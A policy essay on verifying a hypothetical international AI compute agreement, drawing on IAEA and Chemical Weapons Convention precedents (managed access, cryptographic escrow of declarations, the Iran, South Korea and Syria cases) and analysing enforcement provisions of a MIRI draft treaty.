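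Article 7 does not list national security as a reason to manage access. The United States added a separate right to do so for that reason, which states without nuclear weapons do not have, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). It also agreed with the IAEA that hosts may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit instruments to what the visit requires. In exceptional cases, hosts may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

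The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has a nearly identical list for challenge inspections. It adds that hosts may limit laboratory analysis to checking whether a sample contains scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. Hosts may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to inspect instead of seeing them all. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has kept from view is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

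At the navy's base, inspectors could count the servers, read serial numbers and trace the network cables while every screen stayed dark. They would learn how many chips were there and whether the chips could work together on a large training run, but not what the chips had computed, because that information is in the computers the navy had logged off. Managed access would therefore answer most questions about missing chips and unlisted buildings, but few about workloads.

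Managed access is the most mature of these methods, since the IAEA has long used it on real visits. The version for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention has been used only in exercises.

### Rules for the people who have seen the secret

Inspectors can remember what they saw, so an agreement also needs rules about what they may do with it. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organization to request only the minimum information it needs and forbids inspectors to record anything unrelated to compliance. Documents needed only for inspections of one plant can stay locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the organization must notify the inspected state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see its confidential information.

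According to an OPCW handbook supplement (2008), the declaring state has the final say over how secret its own information is. But the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex also requires the OPCW to routinely share members' declarations with the other members, who must protect them at the level set. An AI agreement that copied this rule would send every party's register to its rivals. The IAEA's older safeguards rules forbid the agency to pass what it learns to any state, with narrow exceptions such as reports to its Board. A compute agreement could follow that model if it had an international staff to hold the details and tell governments only its conclusions, but not if it were a purely bilateral treaty in which the rival does the checking.

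The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules are weak on compensation. The Director-General can discipline staff who leak, and in serious cases can waive their immunity from prosecution, but the organization is not liable for the damage. Under similar rules, an AI company whose training method leaked might lose billions of dollars and be able to sue only the inspector responsible.

Secrecy agreements also do little against a government that sends spies. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that US agents had worked undercover on the UN inspection teams in Iraq, as Iraq had long claimed. The Convention keeps nationals of both the accusing and the accused state off a challenge inspection team. That rule would be difficult to apply to AI, because many of the people qualified to inspect a large data center are American or Chinese. The MIRI draft instead requires an inspector from each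 country when approving training runs.

These rules have governed chemical inspections since 1997 and would be fairly easy to copy. They control who else finds out what the verification body learns, but not what the body itself learns.

### A sealed declaration

A state that fears an attack may be unwilling to give even trustworthy inspectors a complete list. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would show an attacker what to bomb. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed that the state write the complete declaration at the start but publish only a short code calculated from it. The state would then reveal the entries in stages, and anyone could check each one against the code.

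The codes come from a hash function, a calculation that turns any message into a short string. A toy version shows how it works. Take two numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculate

code = remainder of (*a*² + 7*b*) ÷ 101

For each site, *a* is the number of chips in thousands and *b* is a secret random number. The state from the earlier examples, with 200,000 H100-equivalents at four sites, might get these codes:

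| Site | Chips (thousands) | Secret number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 42 | 93 |
| 2 | 50 | 17 | 94 |
| 3 | 30 | 66 | 49 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 80 |

The state then combines the codes in pairs with the same formula. Sites 1 and 2 give 15, sites 3 and 4 give 32, and combining 15 with 32 gives 45. The state publishes only the 45.

A year later the state opens the entry for site 4 by disclosing the 20 and the 12, along with the code for site 3 (49) and the joint code for sites 1 and 2 (15). The verification body calculates 80, then 32, then 45, which matches. It learns nothing about how many chips are at the other sites.

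Now suppose the state has secretly moved 5,000 chips out of site 4. It knows that inspectors will find 15,000 there, so it claims to have declared 15,000 all along. The code for site 4 becomes 6, the joint code for sites 3 and 4 becomes 19, and the final code becomes 55 instead of 45, which exposes the false claim.

The toy formula is easy to beat. If the state pretended that its secret number was 37, site 4 would get the code 80 again. A modern hash function produces a 256-bit code, and preparing two declarations with the same code would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 11 billion years at 10^21 attempts a second. The secret numbers must also be long and random, or the other side could test guesses about an entry's contents against its code.

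The real design also helps check whether a declaration is complete. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over North Korea and give every point an entry, even if nothing is there. If the United States suspects a building, it sends the coordinates and North Korea opens that one entry. If the entry lists the site, both sides can wait for a later inspection. If the entry is empty, a special inspection has to establish that nothing forbidden is going on.

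A state could prove in this way that it had declared the unlisted building with the new substation months earlier, without revealing any other site. An AI agreement would need a finer grid, since one industrial park can contain several data centers. It would also need to limit the number of questions, because a government that could ask about every point would soon learn the location of every declared site.

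The verification body learns that the state fixed its answer by a certain date, but not whether the answer was true, so it still has to inspect. If five of 100 entries are false and inspectors open 20 at random, they have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. A state that chose the order of inspections could leave those five until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself, starting with sites that others already know about.

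Chips also move more than warheads would under the freeze that Philippe and colleagues envisioned, so a state would have to publish a new code with every quarterly update. If each signed code also covered the previous one, the state could not secretly change its declaration for an earlier quarter.

Software engineers use hash functions every day, but no arms control treaty has yet relied on such an escrow. Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Researchers have made two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the result stays secure as long as at least one of them does. The United States and China could each choose one.

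Related proposals are still appearing. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state without a treaty partner could commit to a missile limit and periodically show by satellite that randomly chosen silos were empty. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a cryptographic "passport" for tracking each warhead.

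### A data center that both sides trust

An escrow would show that the navy had not changed its records, but someone would still have to examine them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together, where neither can see the other's data.

While the navy's chips ran, security features in the chips, or devices on the network, would hash the code, data and results. The verification body would receive only the hashes, and the navy would keep the originals. According to the forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verification body could later demand a random part of the originals. The navy would send these, encrypted, to the joint center, which would check them against the hashes and re-run a sample of the work. The center would then release an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as "simulation, no training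 found".

The verification body would learn that the records were genuine and that the sampled work matched the navy's description, but not what the simulation was about. It would also learn nothing about chips whose activity the hashes did not cover, so it would still need to inspect the hardware.

Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information. Even 10,000 answers a year would add up to little more than a kilobyte, far too little to steal a model. But a single bit can be valuable if the question is well chosen. A hostile test might ask whether the data included recordings of a particular class of submarine. A navy would therefore want to read the tests in advance, but that would help a cheater prepare work that passed them. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to check that the tests do only what their designers claim, but accept that these checks may never be perfect.

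It is also unclear whose computers the center would use. Another forum post, *If you can't trust, then verify*, notes that in decades of arms control, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. In Cankaya's design, each side re-runs the work on its own computers, so they need no shared chip. Both sides would have to trust only simple analog parts they could inspect.

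Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the re-running. They let one party prove that it did a computation on its private data correctly without showing the data. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* proposes such proofs for large training runs, with the model's design kept secret. It accepts that the proofs are impractical now but argues that this is not a fundamental limitation.

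No joint center exists in 2026. Harack and colleagues think that serious efforts could make the wider system workable within a few years, and that the network devices might take only months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and list small trusted clusters among what still has to be built. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods of this kind at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, and in July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such work, according to Amodo. In the forum discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant suggested starting with checks on inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That order seems sensible, because a joint center could test a finished model without reproducing months of training.

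### Hiding behind secrecy

A violator could use all of these protections too. A government running a banned training job at a naval base would cover the same screens and give the same explanation about submarines. It could also use the negotiations over access to gain time.

A dispute over access to Iran's military complex at Parchin lasted more than three years. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives there as part of work on nuclear weapons, and asked for access in early 2012. Iran refused, and satellite images showed it altering buildings and removing soil. In September 2015 it allowed sampling, but Iranian staff took the samples under IAEA monitoring. In December 2015 the agency reported that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the suspected test building had been used to store chemicals. It also said that Iran's changes to the site had seriously undermined its ability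 to verify what had happened there.

Defenders of shielding reply that secrecy limits how a state can answer a question, but the state must still answer it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may protect its national security but may not use this right "to conceal evasion of its obligations". If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. An honest navy has several ways to do this, which a violator has to keep finding reasons to reject.

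The strength of this reply depends on the treaty's wording. The Convention requires a state to make an effort, which can fail. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol is stricter because the shielding must still let inspectors resolve the question. The American national security exclusion removes the duty altogether, since the United States alone decides when to use it and inspectors have no right to anything in return.

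A compute agreement could instead list acceptable substitutes and require the state to choose one by a deadline. The navy could send a sample to the joint center or let inspectors check regularly that its chips have only slow connections. Until a joint center exists, the list would be short, and some honest states would have no good way to explain a military workload.

Baker and colleagues note that if a state rejects every substitute, a treaty could either presume a violation or treat the refusal as a procedural violation. The second option seems better, because a navy that had trained nothing forbidden might still refuse and accept a penalty to protect its submarines.

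## Judging whether an explanation is good enough

A state can meet every deadline, follow the rules for protecting its secrets and still give an unconvincing explanation. The verification body therefore needs tests for telling good explanations from bad ones, and a way to judge how strongly a bad one counts as evidence of a violation. The IAEA has faced both problems in Iran, where it has been asking since 2019 how traces of uranium got to locations that Iran never declared.

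### Uranium in undeclared places

In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Israeli agents had taken a large archive of nuclear documents out of Iran earlier that year. In 2019 the IAEA sent Iran questions about possible undeclared material and activities. Inspectors visited Turquzabad that year, and Varamin and a place known as Marivan in 2020, according to the IAEA (2025). Samples from all three contained particles of processed uranium, which could not have come from the local soil. There was little to sample at a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, because bulldozers had cleared it years before.

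Iran gave its answers in a June 2025 note, printed in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The status of each question comes from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

| Place | What the IAEA concluded | What Iran said | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Undeclared uranium metal, and work on neutron sources, which can trigger a nuclear explosion | The city cleared the site for a road, and the IAEA closed the matter in 2004 | No more questions since May 2022 |
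| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Another country's mine and laboratory left the uranium, and the explosions disposed of old munitions | No more questions since May 2023 |
| Varamin | A pilot plant for converting uranium, 1999–2003 | A plant for extracting sodium sulfate that closed in 2004, and later sabotage | Open |
| Turquzabad | A store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment, 2009–2018 | Ordinary warehouses and a scrapyard, and later sabotage | Open |

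### Why the IAEA did not believe Iran

Iran's explanation for Varamin is weak because extracting sodium sulfate does not leave uranium behind, so even if the whole story were true, the uranium would still need another explanation. Inspectors also found no trace of the sulfate. Iran replied that this did not rule out extraction, which is fair, since sodium sulfate dissolves easily in water and the plant had been closed for 16 years.

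The dispute at Turquzabad was about shipping containers. The IAEA concluded that they had left the site intact, so their contents might still exist somewhere. Iran said that none had, because workers had cut them up for scrap, and it showed officials a film of how quickly this could be done. The film showed that Iran's account was possible but not that it was true. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IAEA had traced some of the containers back to Varamin, where the operators had sorted them into five "essential" and eight "nonessential" ones. One of the essential containers held small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. Iran objected that a single poor satellite image could not support the claim that the containers went to Turquzabad.

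That left sabotage, which Iran called the most probable source of the particles at both places. On May 28, 2025, three days before the IAEA's director general issued a critical assessment, Iran told one of his deputies that its security services had found new clues, and promised documents "in due course". Iran said it had no video of an intruder because the site had no cameras until it was in the news.

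Sabotage was conceivable because Israeli agents had worked inside Iran and Israel had supplied some of the information behind the IAEA's questions. If Israel had also planted the particles, they could not have independently confirmed that information. However, the IAEA reported that particles at Turquzabad matched material from Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, whose records of uranium metal experiments between 1995 and 2000 did not balance. To produce that match, a saboteur would have needed the right kind of uranium. Iran replied that the laboratory's accounts did balance and that it had never received the data behind the comparison. The IAEA's account was also incomplete, since the agency could not say where some particles enriched to as much as 19 percent had come from, according to Iran International.

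In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had repeatedly "either not answered, or not provided technically credible answers to" its questions. The Board also used the term "technically credible" but did not define it. In practice the term seems to have meant an account that specialists could check against the physical evidence and that proved consistent with it.

The IAEA was slightly more receptive to Iran's answer about Marivan. It called the foreign mine a "possible" explanation and stopped asking, but kept its view that Iran had carried out explosive tests there. It also stopped asking about Lavisan-Shian, after reaching a conclusion that Iran rejects. The IAEA therefore closed both questions without accepting Iran's account of either place. An AI compute agreement should record whether a question is closed separately from whether the explanation was accepted,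 so that a state could not later claim that closing the question had cleared it.

Iran argued that the IAEA's Board had closed all questions about its past nuclear program in 2015, after the director general's "final assessment", which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes. This is a weak objection to questions about samples that inspectors took in 2019 and 2020. Iran's complaint that it first learned of some allegations from the 2025 report is more serious. The IAEA says that it gave Iran detailed information about the basis for its questions in 2019, but outsiders cannot compare the letters to check this. A compute agreement could avoid this dispute by barring the verification body from relying on allegations it had not first sent to the state in writing.

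### The findings of June 2025, and what followed

On June 12, 2025, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to adopt the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025; UN Geneva, 2025). The Board made two separate findings. It found Iran in noncompliance because since 2019 Iran had failed to cooperate fully and on time. It also found, under the rule it had used against North Korea, that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon. The agency could not tell whether the unexplained uranium had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept out of inspectors' reach.

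Iran's note points out that the director general's report also found no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared nuclear weapons-related program. The report's wording was "undeclared structured nuclear program", but the difference doesn't undermine Iran's point. The Board learned a good deal from Iran's failed answers about what Iran had done before 2003, but much less about what it was doing in 2025.

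Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes the following year. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran ended the agreement on November 20, the day the Board adopted another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In the months before the June 2026 report, inspectors entered only one declared site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and Iran did not discuss the old uranium traces.

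The Board had put off reporting the noncompliance finding to the Security Council in order to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report the finding on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

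By then there was a much larger question than the traces. Before the attacks Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and it has not accounted for this stock since. It has also not let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. As of June the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was, and in November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026). A country that has been bombed twice has reasons to hide its stock even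 if it is not building a weapon, so this refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than the same refusal would have been in 2024.

### Five tests, applied to a data center

The dispute suggests that a good explanation is specific, consistent over time, and physically possible. It should also come with documents or witnesses that inspectors can check, and fit evidence that the state does not control.

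Consider the invented site with 100,000 H100s and its unexplained 1 percent gap in one quarter's compute, or 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator might give either of these answers:

| Test | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 10,000 listed chips tested a repaired network from February 3 to 21, and nobody logged the tests | "Routine technical activity" |
| Consistent | The same chips and dates in every reply | Test jobs in April, faulty software in May, test jobs on 500 chips in June |
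| Physically possible | 10,000 chips at half of peak speed for 18 days perform 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the gap | 500 chips at full speed all quarter perform only half that |
| Checkable | Work orders, the repair firm's invoice, and two engineers whom inspectors can interview | A letter from the ministry |
| Fits outside evidence | Inspectors' own power meters show those chips busy on those days | The meters show the 500 chips idle |

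Being specific matters most at the start, because an explanation like "routine technical activity" is too vague to fail any of the other tests. Iran's promise of more evidence of sabotage was too vague in the same way. Fitting outside evidence matters most at the end, because a determined government can invent a detailed, consistent and physically possible story and forge documents to support it.

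Consistency is the easiest test to misuse, because an honest operator's first guess is often wrong. Japan's account of the missing plutonium at Tokai, for example, changed as its engineers learned more. The verification body should accept a correction if the operator explains what was wrong with the earlier answer and how it found the error. The body should be more suspicious if each new answer arrives just after inspectors have disproved the last one.

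Even the good answer does not rule out that the chips were training a banned model. The invoice and the meters show only that a repair took place and that the chips were busy. Inspectors would still want to see the test program run again and compare its power use with the February recordings.

A poor answer can also be true. An operator who says only that the gap is "measurement error" could well be right, since an error of one percentage point in utilization would explain the whole gap. To make it a good answer, the operator would have to let inspectors measure a sample of chips with their own instruments and show that the software reads too high.

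### What a failed explanation proves

To see how far a poor answer should raise suspicion, suppose that 2 percent of 1,000 states cheat. An anomaly appears for 80 percent of the cheats and 10 percent of the honest states. Among the states asked to explain an anomaly, 80 percent of the cheats and 20 percent of the honest states give a poor answer.

| | Cheating | Honest | Share cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
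| All states | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| States with an anomaly | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| … that give a poor answer | 12.8 | 19.6 | 40% |
| … that give a good answer | 3.2 | 78.4 | 4% |

The anomaly raises the probability of cheating from 2 to about 14 percent, and a poor answer raises it to about 40 percent. Most states that give a poor answer are therefore still honest. A good answer lowers the probability to 4 percent, which is twice what it was before the anomaly.

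The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after = odds before × (rate among cheats ÷ rate among honest states)

The starting odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The anomaly multiplies them by 80 ÷ 10 = 8, and the poor answer multiplies them by 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The resulting odds are 32 to 49, which is a probability of 32 ÷ 81, or about 40 percent.

Good record-keeping makes a poor answer stronger evidence of cheating here too. If it cut the rate of poor answers among honest states from 20 to 5 percent, the probability that a state giving a poor answer is cheating would rise from 40 to 72 percent. If every cheat answered badly, instead of 80 percent of them, that probability would rise only from 40 to 45 percent.

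The assumed share of states that cheat matters at least as much. After the same anomaly and the same poor answer, the probability that a state is cheating is 14 percent if 0.5 percent of states cheat and 78 percent if 10 percent do.

The calculation also assumes that an honest state with an anomaly is no more likely than other honest states to answer badly. This is doubtful, because bad records cause both anomalies and poor answers. A second poor answer should also count for less than the first. A company that lost its February logs will answer every question about that month badly, so multiplying by four again, which would give 72 percent, would overstate the evidence.

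Cheats would also learn to prepare better stories. If only 30 percent of them answered badly, a poor answer would raise the probability of cheating from 14 to just 20 percent, and a good one would lower it only to 12.5 percent. This is a strong reason to insist on evidence from outside the state, which is harder for cheats to prepare.

### How little is known about these rates for AI

The 2 percent figure is not absurd for nuclear material. Over half a century, the IAEA's Board has found six states in noncompliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), about 3 percent of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, and those systems caught all of them. But weaker systems repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and these counts leave out any violations that no one discovered.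 More states might be tempted to cheat on an AI agreement, since a secret training run could have commercial as well as military value.

No one has measured the other rates for AI, because no state has made a declaration under a compute agreement. The assumption that 80 percent of cheats produce an anomaly is probably too generous for a single run hidden in a very large data center. The invented site's compute alarm would go off about 1.4 percent of the time for a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP and 1 percent of the time for an honest site. It would therefore multiply the odds of cheating by 1.4 instead of 8. A poor answer after that alarm would raise the probability of cheating to about 10 percent, so inspectors should not treat every anomaly as equally serious. A missing rack of chips with known serial numbers would be much stronger evidence, as the processed uranium found in a scrapyard was.

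An AI compute agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China, and nobody can count cases to work out how often either one cheats. Each government would therefore start from its own estimate of the chance that the other had cheated. The same anomaly and poor answer that raised a neutral observer's estimate from 2 to 40 percent would raise a government's from 20 to 89 percent. The government and the observer could agree on every test of the explanation and still disagree about whether the state had cheated.

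## What should follow from an unsatisfactory explanation

A poor answer usually leaves the other parties unsure what happened. In the earlier example of 1,000 states, an anomaly followed by a poor answer raised the chance of cheating to about 40 percent, so most such states were honest. An agreement therefore needs responses suited to suspicion as well as to proven violations. The IAEA's Board has long had both and has used them unevenly. The MIRI draft includes some very strong responses, but the United States and China could each veto most of those aimed at itself.

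### A scale of eight responses

The possible responses run from another letter to measures that would otherwise be illegal.

| Response | Evidence it should need | Harm if the state is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| A further question with a deadline | Any anomaly, or an answer too vague to check | Staff time |
| Wider access, such as a visit to an unlisted building | No answer, or one that conflicts with other evidence | Some loss of secrecy, a few days' disruption |
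| Closer monitoring of the site | A doubt that a visit did not settle | The cost of equipment and inspectors, longer exposure |
| Suspension of the activity | Specific signs of a banned run that could finish before the inquiry does | Lost use of the chips |
| Inability-to-verify finding | Proof that the state withheld access or records it owed | Suspicion from rivals |
| Noncompliance finding | Proof that the state broke a named obligation | A false verdict that others may use to justify sanctions or force |
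| Loss of chip supply or other benefits | Either finding, with heavier losses for the second | Damage to companies and users that did nothing wrong |
| Countermeasures | A proven, serious breach that milder steps have not ended | Retaliation, and perhaps the end of the agreement |

The amount of evidence should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the state is cheating, H the harm a response would prevent if it is, and C the harm the response would do if it is not. The response is worth taking if

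p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the example, the probability of a violation, p, was 14 percent after the anomaly alone. At that probability, a response is justified only if the harm it would do to an innocent state (C) is at most about a sixth of the harm it would prevent if the state were guilty (H). If a poor answer raises p to 40 percent, C can be up to two-thirds of H. If C is nine times H, p must be above 90 percent.

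People who accept this rule can still disagree sharply about enforcement because they disagree about H, the harm a secret run could do. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could kill everyone, so even a small probability of a secret run justifies drastic steps for them. A government that expects a secret run to produce a slightly better chatbot would want near certainty before it cut off another country's chip supply.

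The table ranks the responses roughly by how hostile they are, but a more hostile response does not always cost more. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), switching off the invented site's 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day, while an inability-to-verify finding costs nothing directly. The verification body should be able to skip steps, because a run that could finish within days may have to be suspended before a second round of questions.

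A noncompliance finding should name the obligation that the state broke. A late reply and a secret training run would both be breaches, and without that detail other governments could treat a late reply as if it were a secret training run.

### South Korea in 2004

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that scientists at its Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most. The government said it had learned of the work only that June. It disclosed the work with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had just taken effect there.

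South Korea's confession looked less voluntary once inspectors had reconstructed the history set out in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The government had refused to let them visit the laser center in December 2002 and again in April 2003. It admitted them in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still insisted that the laser program used no nuclear material. The August declaration also left out some of the work to turn uranium into metal, which inspectors discovered only through their own checks.

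South Korea took even longer to admit a plutonium experiment. In 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul. South Korea acknowledged nothing when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999. In March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding, it admitted that scientists had dissolved irradiated fuel in 1982 to study how to separate plutonium. It had told the IAEA that this fuel was never irradiated and had been discarded.

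The IAEA's report listed these as failures to report. On November 26 the Board called them a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA 2004), but noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The Board welcomed South Korea's corrections and cooperation, and did not find the country in noncompliance or send the case to the Security Council.

*The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) contrasts this with the treatment of Iran, whose laser experiments had used 8 kilograms of uranium metal to South Korea's 3.5. The comparison leaves out that Iran was also building an industrial enrichment plant. The Board's treatment of Romania and Libya is harder to reconcile with its treatment of South Korea. It had found Romania in noncompliance over a small plutonium experiment that a new government had itself reported. In March 2004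 it also found Libya in noncompliance, while praising its openness, and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. It could have handled South Korea the same way, and its decision not to was probably due in part to South Korea's good standing as an American ally.

### Syria in 2011

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The United States said the following year that the building had been a nuclear reactor, and Syria said it was a military building with no nuclear purpose. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of man-made uranium. Syria then refused to discuss the site further.

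In June 2011 the IAEA Board found Syria in noncompliance for building an undeclared reactor and reported it to the Security Council. In its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Board criticized Syria's explanations as short on detail and unsupported by documents. It relied on the agency's conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Seventeen members voted in favor, six voted against, and eleven abstained.

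Some governments thought "very likely" too weak for such a finding. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that the IAEA had told them its experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. It also reports that the director general, Yukiya Amano, did not request a special inspection, although Washington urged him to. If Syria had refused one, the refusal would have supported an inability-to-verify finding, as North Korea's had, and the Board would not have needed to decide what the building was.

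The evidence against South Korea was stronger, since it had confessed and inspectors had sealed its equipment. Syria received the harsher response because a reactor is far more serious than 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, and because Syria had stopped cooperating. Both are reasonable grounds for a harsher response, but neither determines whether a country is in breach. To be lenient with South Korea, the Board could have found it in breach without imposing a penalty.

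The finding had little practical effect. Russia and China had voted against it, and the Security Council did nothing. The case stayed open until the government of Bashar al-Assad fell and its successors let inspectors in. In September 2026 the agency again concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and that Syria had made fuel for it, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). The Board then agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in noncompliance. A statement in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IAEA Board of Governors* welcomes the report as proof that the earlier findings were accurate and that it was worth keeping the case open. That is fair, but a case resolved this slowly would come too late to stop a banned training run, which would have ended fifteen years earlier.

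The bombing also made the facts harder to establish. The Board's resolution noted the director general's regret over the use of force before the agency could investigate.

### The MIRI draft's answer to a poor explanation

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a state must acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that does not settle the concern, the party that raised it can turn to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can ask the Coalition Technical Body for more documents or approve a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

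These penalties all depend on a violation. Article XI sets no specific consequence for a missed deadline or a vague reply, and it has no equivalent of the IAEA's inability-to-verify finding. A state asked about an unlisted building could therefore do fairly well by answering on time and giving little information.

Article X does more to keep evidence from disappearing. Once the Council has called for a challenge inspection, the state has 24 hours to provide access. During that time another party can watch the site, and its officials can search people and vehicles as they leave, which would make it much harder to truck servers away. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The state must also approve the inspectors, but it would do so from lists drawn up in advance, which should make visa disputes like the one that blocked the chemical weapons team in Syria less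 likely.

Declared data centers come under a stricter rule. Under Article VII(3), if the technical body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance that nobody is using the hardware for banned work, the owner must power the hardware off, and inspectors or approved instruments must check that it stays off. This is an attractive fallback because verifying that a chip is off, which could be done mostly with a power meter, is much easier than verifying what it is computing.

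The rule applies no matter whose fault the uncertainty is, so an operator who had opened every log could lose the use of its chips because the inspectors' sensors were too crude. Scher and colleagues accept that current technology probably has security flaws, and that chips would need continuous on-site monitoring or would have to stay off until better tools exist. A strict technical body could therefore switch off a large part of the world's AI capacity at the start, before any state had failed to explain anything. Owners would be more likely to accept the rule if the agreement compensated those who had cooperated fully.

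Article VII also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. This would help against an owner who refused to switch the chips off, but a hacker who found the same mechanism could disable a country's data centers.

### Protective Actions

International law already allows countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state takes to make another state stop breaking its obligations. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. A state that mistakenly takes them against a country that has done nothing wrong is responsible for its own breach. A party to a compute agreement could withhold its own chip data or stop admitting inspectors, much as the United States withheld data and stopped admitting inspectors after Russia suspended New START.

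The Protective Actions in Article XII go much further and include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against another party or an outside state if there is "credible evidence" that that state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The acting state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties agree not to retaliate.

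Scher and colleagues defend this as a deterrent. They think it better to state the limits in advance, because governments that feared a superintelligence would probably act anyway. They also hope that the five-day deadline is short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before striking.

One objection is that the draft appeals to the right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments reject the idea that this right covers a danger that is not yet imminent. A state outside the agreement would also not have consented to its terms.

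The draft's presumption about the aim of unauthorized training creates a second problem. The attacker would not have to show what a model was for, so the hospital network with its unauthorized medical model could meet the test for a strike. Requiring necessity and proportionality should prevent that, but the government that wants to strike is the first to judge both. The presumption should not apply to Article XII.

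### Who decides when both can veto

The Executive Council makes proactive decisions only by consensus, and each member can also veto the decisions of the technical body. China could therefore block a challenge inspection on its territory, cancel an order to power off a Chinese data center, and prevent the Council from finding that China had violated the agreement. The United States could do the same. The two countries could use the full range of responses against a third country, as long as they agreed.

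The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

Protective Actions, however, require no prior approval. The Council reviews them afterwards, and a Council member can veto a finding against itself. Under the current draft, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data center but not to sabotage one. This creates a bad incentive for a worried government with little time to choose sabotage over inspection.

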